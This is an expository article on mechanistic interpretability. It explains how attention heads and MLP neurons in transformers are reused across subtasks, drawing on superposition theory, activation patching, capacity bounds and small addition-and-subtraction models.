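# How transformers use one attention head or neuron for several subtasks

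## What does it mean for one component to do several jobs?

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They predict what comes next in a text, and they can translate a sentence, add two numbers or finish a line of code with one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, have found that the parts inside a transformer often contribute to several tasks. But a part that serves two tasks may be doing the same thing in both or something different in each, and the most common experiments do not show which.

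### Inside a transformer

The model works on tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a token can be a whole word or part of one, so "interpretability" might enter the model as "interpret" and "ability". The most common models are autoregressive, meaning they estimate which token is most likely to follow the tokens so far.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits the study of individual parts. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. The stream passes through layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part reads the stream through a linear map, computes a result and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any depth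 is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier parts have added, and information stays there unless a later part cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head often works in only 64 or 128. So two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

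Attention heads move information between positions. Each attention layer holds several heads, which run side by side and add their results independently. For the token at position $i$, a head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key, $k_j$. The attention from $i$ to $j$ is then

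$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Without it, long vectors tend to produce large scores, and the softmax then passes back almost no signal to learn from.

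The head's output at position $i$ is the attention-weighted sum of the source vectors, passed through a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The two formulas correspond to two halves of the head. The QK circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment: run a model that has only attention layers, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. One half can therefore be complicated while the other is simple. For example, a head can have an elaborate rule for where to attend but only copy what it attends to.

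An MLP neuron is simpler than a head. It takes a weighted sum of the stream at one position and applies a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds that much of one fixed vector back to the stream, whereas a head can write in many directions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, because it affects how much a head or neuron can carry. Heads, neurons and whole MLP blocks are the model's components. A subtask is a step that a task requires, such as adding two digits or finding a repeated name.

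### Features, and why components do not line up with them

A component such as an attention head or neuron is a unit of the architecture, and it need not correspond to a single unit of meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the feature as the basic unit instead. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents one property, such as a curve at a certain angle. In a language model, the property may belong to the input or to the next token.

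Some neurons respond to a single feature, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated ones. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these had no subtle quality in common, because pictures optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. Polysemantic neurons make networks hard to interpret because, if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

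A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was rarely active, it represented more of them, with some interference between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also lists other possible causes of polysemantic neurons, including features that don't line up with neurons and redundancy encouraged by noise in training. An attention head can be polysemantic even without superposition, since it has room to write unrelated results in separate directions.

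The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ lists how strongly each is present (mostly zero) and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty that keeps $z$ sparse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that this objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. A feature with a clear meaning may still play no part in the model's own computation. Even if editing along a direction changes the output as intended, the model may not normally use that direction to produce its output. The survey describes a direction that combined two parts, one that tracked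 a concept but had no effect on the output and one that could change the output but was normally inactive. Editing along that direction changed the answer through a path the unedited model never used.

### Ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers consider causally responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest such set. The evidence for a circuit comes mainly from interventions.

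Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what stops working. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which is a little more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Both methods are sensitive to any information the component carries, whether the text's language, its topic or the fact in question. They can also understate a component's importance, because backup heads sometimes take over when the usual head is ablated. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

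Activation patching, a more selective method, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then "The Colosseum is in". It then processes the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Everything the two prompts share stays constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find.

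Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. If a later component needs both of two earlier ones, restoring either alone does nothing, and corrupting either alone breaks the behaviour. If it needs only one of the two, restoring either alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting either alone does nothing. Path patching narrows the test by letting the change reach only one chosen later component.

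Patching one site at a time misses interactions between sites, even when done carefully. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses in an idealised setting, where the output depends on several sites through a cubic polynomial. With affine connections (linear plus a constant), single-site patching misses 30 per cent of the dimensions of that class of functions when there are two sites, and 71.4 per cent when there are five. These figures are not error rates for real models, but one would expect interactions when components share work.

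### Four things that "reuse" can mean

When a component matters for two tasks, the tasks could differ in what the component responds to, what it writes, or how later layers use the result. "Reuse" covers at least four combinations of these differences, and the examples below are invented to distinguish them.

A component has a general function if it performs the same operation in every task, on different content. For example, a head might copy the most recent capitalised word, which is a character's name in a story and a country in a news report. We could identify such a head by writing a single rule from the stories alone and checking that it also predicts where the head attends and what it writes in the news reports. We could also check the weights, as Luger and colleagues do by passing features through a head's key matrix and looking at which ones end up close together. If features that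 are unrelated in the residual stream are close together after this step, the head probably treats them as instances of one thing.

A component with a switched function performs different operations in different contexts. For example, a head might copy the previous word in prose but find the matching opening bracket in computer code. The rule from prose would fail in code, and moving the same few tokens from one setting to the other would change where the head attends or what it writes. The head's activations may also fall into separate clusters, although Luger and colleagues treat clusters as a hint rather than a test.

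The distinction between a general and a switched function is less sharp than the examples suggest. A head's weights are the same for every input, so strictly speaking it computes one mathematical function. Calling that function switched means that no known short description covers all of the head's behaviour, and researchers might still find one that does. Showing that a function is general therefore requires a rule precise enough for tests to prove it wrong, which researchers often lack.

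Parallel outputs arise when a component computes several results at once and the task needs only some of them. For example, an MLP block given two dates might always write both which came first and how many years apart they are. This differs observably from a switched component, which would leave out the result that the prompt doesn't need. To confirm that the two results are separate, a researcher could patch only the part of the output that encodes the number of years. This should change the answer to "How many years apart?" but not the answer to "Which came first?"

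In a changed effect, the component's output is the same, but later layers use it differently depending on the task. For example, a head might write "this clause contains a negation" in the same direction and at the same strength in every task. Later layers would use that signal to lower the rating when the task is to rate a review, and to favour "any" over "some" when the task is to complete a sentence. Studying the head alone would reveal no difference, so the test is to make the same change to its output under both tasks and compare the effects downstream.

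In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about which arrows connect three points, A, B and C, and varied only the instruction. One instruction was to check whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other was to check whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. Under each instruction, they pushed a head's output by the same amount in the same direction and measured the response of later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open model, one later head's response more than doubled between the path task and the direct-arrow task, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 standardised units per unit of push. Another head's response nearly disappeared, going from −0.0145 to 0.00101.

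Real components can mix these cases. In two larger models, Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact from the one the written instruction asked for. The same heads then responded to different facts and also influenced later components differently. Parallel outputs also involve a changed effect if later layers use a result in one task but not in another. They differ from the other cases in that the component's output contains more than one result.

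Ablation cannot distinguish these four cases. Removing the copying head, the bracket head, the date block or the negation head would harm both of the tasks it serves, and the scores could look the same each time. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does.

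### Naming a head from one task

Researchers often study a head on one narrow set of prompts and name it after what it does there. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises these discrete names, partly because heads have more than one role. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A single head may also be the wrong unit to name. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in separate parts of the residual stream, but the same head could update more than one factor, and a head that looked meaningless alone could belong to a group that carried out a precise computation.

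The name given to a reused component can mislead in different ways, depending on the kind of reuse. "Character-name head" is too narrow for a head that copies any capitalised word. "Previous-word head" is accurate for prose but not for code. Naming the date block after its role in questions about order leaves out the number of years, which the block computes every time. "Rating-lowering head" credits the negation head with something that later layers do, and only in one task. An engineer who relied on that name and removed the head to stop unfairly low ratings would also damage the model's choice between "any" and "some", and testing only on reviews would not reveal the damage.

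## How can one head or neuron carry several computations?

An attention head could compute several results at once by writing them in separate directions, as in this invented example. A model reads either "7 plus 4" or "7 minus 4". An earlier layer has stored the pair (7, 7) at the first number and (4, −4) at the second, using two perpendicular directions of the residual stream. At the answer position, a head attends equally to both numbers, which averages the pairs to (5.5, 1.5). The head's output matrix doubles this to (11, 3). The output therefore holds 7 + 4 in one direction and 7 − 4 in the other, whichever operation the prompt names.

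Two MLP neurons can then select the answer. Let *plus* be 1 if the prompt says "plus" and 0 otherwise, and let *minus* work the same way. Both neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their outputs add up to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{sum} - 100 \times \text{minus}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{difference} - 100 \times \text{plus})$$

For "7 plus 4", the second neuron receives 3 − 100 = −97 and outputs zero, which leaves 11 from the first. For "7 minus 4", the first neuron receives 11 − 100 = −89 and outputs zero, which leaves 3 from the second. The head outputs both the sum and the difference each time, and the neurons let only one through. They would fail on "4 minus 7", because ReLU would turn −3 into zero, so handling negative answers would require another neuron. These weights don't come from a trained model, though researchers have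 trained small transformers on addition and subtraction together.

### How much room a head has

A head applies its value and output matrices in sequence, so they act as a single matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. This matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but everything it carries passes through the much shorter value vector. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can transmit, is therefore at most the head dimension. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream. That still leaves plenty of room for reuse, since a head of dimension 64 can pass on 64 independent numbers and the arithmetic head uses only two. *Beyond Components* splits the heads and MLPs of trained language models into orthogonal directions and reports independent computations inside single components.

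The sum and the difference can each be read exactly in this example because their directions are at right angles. If the two directions instead had a cosine of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, a neuron reading along the difference direction would also pick up a tenth of the sum and get 3 + 0.1 × 11 = 4.1 instead of 3. This unwanted contribution is called interference. It is larger for the difference than for the sum, which would read as 11.3 instead of 11, because the sum is the bigger number.

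With two results, later layers can remove the interference. A neuron could read along a slightly tilted direction, at right angles to the sum's direction, and get exactly 3. The same correction works for any number of results whose directions are linearly independent, so in principle a head can avoid interference if it carries no more results than it has dimensions. If three results share two dimensions, however, no choice of reading directions can isolate all three. A network that packs results this tightly relies on most of them being zero at any one time.

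### Several reasons to attend

A head can also have several unrelated reasons to attend to a token. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the product of query and key splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\; f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b$$

Here $z_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the attending position, $z_b(j)$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the position under consideration, and $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the features' directions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this expansion in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. One of their prompts mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features drew attention to the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the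 query matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the query matched the same feature in the key. The two matches were independent reasons to attend to "Sue", because the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

In that prompt both reasons favour the same token, but the formula does not require this. One pair of features could occur only in prose and another only in code, and the head would then follow a different rule in each. A head can therefore have a switched function although its weights never change. The softmax complicates this by making positions compete. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it did not attend to the others, so the same pair of features can matter more in one prompt than in another.

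The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ also has limited rank. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head of rank $r$ can nevertheless recognise more than $r$ subspaces if it encodes them sparsely in nearly orthogonal directions. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, works out what this costs. In Adler's set-up there are $m$ items, and each must attend to one particular other item. The items' vectors have only $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, fewer than $m$, so they overlap. When one head handles $B$ of these pairings, the overlaps produce noise of roughly

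$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}} \sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

while the signal grows in proportion to the key length $d_k$. A head that handles eight times as many pairings therefore has eight times the noise, and needs to be about 64 times as wide to stay reliable. It is cheaper to divide the pairings among several narrow heads. Adler's experiments bear this out: with 256 items in 32 dimensions, a single head did much worse than several small heads with the same total width. The advantage of several heads persisted in a full transformer layer that used the word vectors of GPT-2, an older language model.

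Adler's construction still assigns $d_{\text{model}}$ pairings to each head rather than just one, which in this case would mean eight heads with 32 pairings each. The pairings are arbitrary, so no short rule covers them, which makes this a very clear example of a switched function. Adler also notes that the comparison holds within this type of construction and does not rule out a better design for a single head.

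### When one head cannot support two tasks

One head can easily handle both the sum and the difference of two numbers because both require equal attention to the two numbers. The smallest and the largest number in a list are harder to combine. A head can find the smallest by giving small numbers much more weight, so that the smallest dominates the average. It can find the largest by doing the reverse, but it can't do both in the same pass.

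Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, turn this conflict into a theorem. A single head attends over a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$, with one fixed query. One linear classifier must read the minimum from the head's output and another must read the maximum, and both must be right for every possible list. The value vectors have $d$ components, each component has at most $p$ binary digits after the point, and no vector is longer than $\ell$. Hsu and Xu prove that

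$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{ \left\lfloor 1 + \sqrt{M-1} \right\rfloor,\; \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

The left side measures how much information the value vectors can hold. For the minimum alone, Hsu and Xu construct a head with about $8 \ln M$ integer components, and a small change gives a head for the maximum. Two heads can therefore support both tasks with exponentially smaller dimension or precision than one head needs.

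Whether the theorem rules out a shared head depends on the length of the lists and the range of the numbers. For lists of 2,001 numbers between 1 and 1,000,001, the right side of the formula is 1,000, while the left side for the minimum-only head is about 488, so no single head of that size can support both tasks. For lists of 201 numbers between 1 and 10,001, the right side is 100 and the left side for the same kind of head is about 304, so the theorem does not rule out a shared head, though it does not prove that one exists.

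The proof starts from the weights that the head gives to the numbers from 1 to $M$. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any such sequence contains a subsequence of about $\sqrt{M}$ numbers, not necessarily adjacent, along which the weights only rise or only fall. If they rise, the smaller numbers get less weight than the larger ones. To find the minimum, the classifier must notice a small number even when it appears only once in a list full of larger ones, so its value vector has to stand out from all of theirs. If the weights fall, the same argument applies to large numbers and the maximum. Either way, one of the two tasks requires a long series of value vectors to be nearly independent of each other, which takes many dimensions or very precise components.

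For some pairs of tasks, extra dimensions do not help. The exclusive-or of two bits is true when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier could compute it from two simpler results, whether both bits are 1 and whether at least one is, but a single head cannot provide both. The head's outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are weighted averages of its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they lie on the line segment between those two. No linear classifier can put the ends of a segment on one side and points between them on the other, as exclusive-or requires. Two heads solve the problem. Hsu and Xu extend the result to $n$ bits: if a polynomial of degree $D$ is applied to the combined output of $H$ heads, then $D \times H$ must be at least $n$. With a quadratic readout, for example, eight bits require at least four heads.

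These theorems limit parallel outputs more than reuse in general. Hsu and Xu fix the query, but a head in a full transformer can receive a query that depends on the instruction. It could then favour small numbers when the task is to find the minimum and large ones when the task is to find the maximum. That would be a switched function, which the theorem doesn't cover. The limits also depend on the readout. Hsu and Xu note that a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if the dimension or precision is high enough.

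### Separate features, shared heads

Artificial data whose hidden structure is known can show how heads divide up their work. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent hidden processes, called factors. At each step, every factor emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined a single token from a set of 432. The transformer received only these tokens, with no indication that each one combined five symbols.

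To predict the next token, the model must track what the previous tokens imply about each of the five factors. Tracking every combination of states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Tracking each factor separately takes two dimensions per factor, or ten in total, and loses no information when the factors are independent. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in a four-layer transformer's activations, and the factors occupied orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.

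It would be natural to expect one head, or one group of heads, for each factor. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains why the same head can nevertheless update several: each factor's update constrains only the total that all the heads write into that factor's subspace. In simplified form, the total that factor $f$ receives at position $i$ from an earlier position $j$ is

$$\sum_h A^{h}_{ij}\, c^{h}_{f}$$

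where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays and $c^h_f$ is the strength with which it writes into the subspace of factor $f$.

Many combinations of heads give the same total. Suppose one factor requires a contribution of 0.7 from the previous token and 0.3 from the token before it, while another requires 0.6 and 0.4. Two specialised heads could each attend in the proportions required for one factor. A head that attends 0.9 and 0.1, together with one that attends 0.5 and 0.5, could also produce these totals. Both would write at half strength for the first factor, while for the second, the first head would write at a quarter of full strength and the second at three quarters. The model's predictions would be identical, but neither head's attention pattern would match the proportions for either factor, and ablating either head would harm both factors.

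For such cases, the study proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace. In the illustration, the equivalent calculation would add the two heads' contributions and recover 0.7 and 0.3 for one factor and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other. In some of the trained models, heads specialised in one factor. In others, heads combined to serve one factor or contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the hidden process (roughly, how quickly its past stops mattering). So orthogonal features are weak evidence that separate heads handle them. The method requires knowing the subspaces in advance, which is possible with artificial data and much harder with ordinary text.

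### More functions than neurons

A single neuron writes along only one fixed vector, so it cannot keep two results separate. A group of neurons can keep several results separate, and it may compute more functions than it has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one neuron can carry several computations, using a task called Universal AND. The input is a set of features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the task is to determine for every pair whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. With 1,000 features, using a separate neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons.

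Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it activates whenever at least two of its features are present. A neuron connected to A, B, C and D computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B + C + D - 1)$. It outputs 1 when only A and B are present, but also when only C and D are, so its output alone doesn't show which pair is present. A later layer detects whether A and B are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Few of these neurons are also connected to both C and D, so the average stays low when only C and D are present.

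This works only if few features are present at once. If half of them were present, most neurons would activate, and the average for A and B would be high even when both were absent. In the proof, the bound on the error with $s$ features present rises with $s^2$ if A or B is among them and with $s^3$ if neither is. Doubling the number of present features therefore multiplies the bound by four or eight, unless the layer also becomes wider.

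### What the bounds say

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the known bounds and their conditions. The table below gives the main bounds as growth rates, without constant factors. $F$ is the number of input features, $P$ is the number of features to store or compute, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

| What the layer or network must do | Neurons | Conditions | Source |
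|---|---|---|---|
| Store $P$ features in readable form | $\log P$ | A fixed number present at once; no new computation | Shi and colleagues |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of $F$ features, each with its own input coordinate | $(\log F)^8 / \varepsilon^2$ | A fixed number present at once; linear readout | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of $F$ features that are themselves in superposition | $\sqrt{F} / \varepsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors | As above, with a specially designed input encoding | Hänni and colleagues |

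Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study the harder problem of designing one architecture that, with suitable weights, can compute any chosen list of $P$ ANDs in any order. This takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{P \log P}$ neurons, and their design needs about $\sqrt{P} \log P$. It follows that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ features, although they can store a number that grows exponentially with $n$.

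Adler and Shavit's lower limit seems to conflict with Hänni and colleagues' result, but Shi and colleagues explain that the two concern different problems. All the pairwise ANDs of $F$ features make about $F^2/2$ outputs, so the lower limit would be larger than $F$, yet Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. Computing all these ANDs, called universal AND, is one fixed task. Adler and Shavit's limit comes from counting the bits the weights need to specify which task, out of a huge family, the network should do. It assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, and a particular function may need fewer neurons.

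The more generous bounds are also less practical than they look. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put $(\log_2 F)^8$ at about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair of features would take about 500 billion neurons, so the saving at that size is only a factor of 20, before accounting for the error term or constants. The bounds are good evidence that shared computation is possible, but they give little indication of how much of it a real layer contains.

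Real models also compute over many layers. Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from single logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. Some of the original mathematics was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it. If the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each small circuit has $d$, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once, the number that fit is about

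$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Take a network 1,000 neurons wide and circuits 10 neurons wide. Giving every circuit its own neurons would fit 100 of them. The formula allows about 10,000 if only one is active at a time and 2,500 if two are. With ten active, it allows 100, and sharing gains nothing.

Depth makes sharing harder because errors carry over from one layer to the next. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones, whose weights are still in the network, and some of that signal returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, so a single-layer toy model doesn't have them. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of the scheme with hand-written weights for many small rotation circuits. The scheme worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, where $T$ is the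 number of circuits, $d$ is the width of each circuit, and $D$ is the width of the large network. By that standard, the large network would have to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before sharing neurons could fit more circuits than giving each circuit its own. The networks in the test were too small to allow much sharing.

### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) re-examined an early toy model in which training had seemed to reach them. The model had 50 neurons and appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of them non-zero at a time. The paper found that it outperformed a model that handled 50 inputs and ignored the rest mostly because its architecture mixed other inputs into the target values.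 Without the mixing, it did no better than that simpler model.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the functions perfectly and dropped the others. When they instead trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions.

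They then tested whether the choice of neurons identified the function. They took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons belonging to another input. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output then corresponded to the second input. Because inputs shared neurons, active inputs leaked into the outputs of inactive ones, and the network limited the leak by making all its outputs too small. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave a similar solution, so the result does not depend on using the fourth power. The experiment shows that training can produce shared neurons, but it does not show how often this happens, since the network has only one layer and language models train on a different objective.

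Researchers can also find apparent shared computation that training did not produce. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable, as long as few inputs are present. So if a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations can read "A and B", it may be reading something that random weights would supply anyway. As Shi and colleagues point out, only evidence about later layers can show that the model uses the result.

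## How does a small model share its parts between addition and subtraction?

Small arithmetic models are useful for studying parallel outputs because their tasks break down into a few subtasks with easily checked results. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) studied 23 small "mixed" transformers that both add and subtract. They conclude that some attention heads supply the digit for an addition and the digits for two kinds of subtraction at the same time. Other heads read the operator and the sign, and the last layer produces only the digit needed for the answer.

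### One pair of digits, three answers

The models read two numbers of equal length, one digit per token, and produce a sign and the digits of the answer from left to right. Quirke and colleagues sort the questions into addition, subtraction with a positive answer, and subtraction with a negative answer. The last class needs its own calculation because 170 − 340 is the negative of 340 − 170, so each column has to subtract the first number's digit from the second's.

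Suppose a column has a 7 in the first number and a 4 in the second. The table shows the result of each subtask for this pair, where $D$ is the first digit and $D'$ is the second. "Mod 10" means adding or removing tens until the result lies between 0 and 9, so 11 becomes 1 and −3 becomes 7.

| Subtask | Rule | Result for 7 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum digit (SA) | $(D + D') \bmod 10$ | 1 |
| Difference digit (MD) | $(D - D') \bmod 10$ | 3 |
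| Reversed difference digit (ND) | $(D' - D) \bmod 10$ | 7 |
| Carry (SC) | Is $D + D'$ at least 10? | Yes |
| Borrow, positive answer (MB) | Is $D$ smaller than $D'$? | No |
| Borrow, negative answer (NB) | Is $D'$ smaller than $D$? | Yes |

Each of the first three results is the correct tens digit for one of these calculations: 370 + 140 = 510, 370 − 140 = 230 and 170 − 340 = −170. To identify the correct result, the model uses two more subtasks: OPR, which reads the operator, and SGN, which reads the sign that the model has already produced. If the operator is plus, the addition result is correct, and if it is minus, the sign determines which of the two subtraction results is correct.

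The digit also depends on the column to its right. In 370 − 145 = 225, the units column has to borrow, so the tens digit is 7 − 4 − 1 = 2. Carries and borrows can travel much further than one column. A model that writes from left to right must begin the answer to 44444 + 55556 with the 1 of 100000, although the carry that produces it starts in the units column. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analysed an earlier one-layer model that failed on long chains like this and got about 1 per cent of questions wrong.

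The later models have two or more layers and handle these chains by sorting columns into three types. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to 9 does only if it receives a carry. In 44444 + 55556, the units column sums to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the carry passes through every column.

For subtraction, the models compare the two digits in each column. If the answer is positive, a smaller first digit means a definite borrow, equal digits mean a possible borrow and a larger first digit means no borrow. If the answer is negative, a larger first digit means a definite borrow and a smaller one means no borrow. One comparison can therefore serve both kinds of subtraction if later parts of the model use its result differently depending on the sign. The comparison would then have a changed effect rather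 than parallel outputs, so a single model can combine several kinds of reuse.

### From an addition model to a mixed one

Heads can perform separate subtasks when a model only adds. In the one-layer model, three heads contributed to each middle digit of the answer. One supplied the sum digit for that column, and the other two handled carries from the two columns to its right. Quirke and Barez applied mean ablation to each head and measured the loss on questions that needed only sum digits. Ablating the sum-digit head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They suggest that the MLP then looks up the answer from 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of the heads' results, but did not test this.

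This division results partly from the choice of architecture. Quirke and Barez used three heads because that number separated the subtasks most clearly. A model with two heads also worked, but several subtasks then seemed to share a head. So even within addition, how many subtasks a head performs may depend on how many heads the model has.

Quirke and colleagues trained nine of the mixed models from scratch. They started the other 14 from an accurate addition-only model, copying its weights into the first two layers and first three heads of the new model. They then trained these models on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition, with extra examples of rare carries and borrows. In two of the 14, they also reset some of the copied parts to their original weights every 100 training steps.

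Quirke and colleagues say in their introduction that one of their methods of transferring weights leads to better subtraction than training from scratch. The individual results are less clear. The table shows wrong subtraction answers per million questions and leaves out the two models with resets.

| Digits per number | Trained from scratch | Started from an addition model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 52 |
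| 6 | 0 | 0 to 5 (six models) |
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 33 | 4 |
| 10 | 295 | 7 |
| 11 | 13 | 1,120 |

Models that started from addition weights made fewer errors than those that didn't at 7, 9 and 10 digits, but more at 5, 8 and 11. Most of these pairs also differ in random seed, shape or length of training. In the only exactly matched pair, at six digits, neither model made subtraction errors. At 11 digits, the two models share a seed and a shape and differ only slightly in training length, and the one that started from addition did far worse on both operations. These runs show that a model can build subtraction on top of addition weights, but not that doing so reliably helps.

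A six-digit model whose useful heads were reset every 100 steps made 8 subtraction errors per million. Another six-digit model, whose useful MLP layers were also reset, made 3,120. This may mean that the heads could do much the same work for subtraction as for addition, while the MLPs needed new rules. The evidence is limited, though, because there is only one model of each kind, the two have different numbers of heads, and weights can change a little in 100 steps.

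### Which parts serve which questions

Quirke and colleagues divide the models into nodes, each of which is an attention head or an MLP layer at one token position, so a single head counts as many nodes. To find the useful ones, they mean-ablated each node and recorded which answer digits and which types of question went wrong. They also checked which tokens each head attended to, and whether its outputs fell into two or three clusters, as expected of a carry signal.

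They then automated the search. For each subtask, they specified in advance which input digits a node should attend to, which answer digit its removal should affect, and how hard a question must be for that effect to appear. A program then looked for nodes that met these criteria. In all 15 two-layer addition models, it found the subtasks of the same basic algorithm, in a workable order. But the program can find only subtasks that someone has specified, so a model could pass these tests and still contain other steps.

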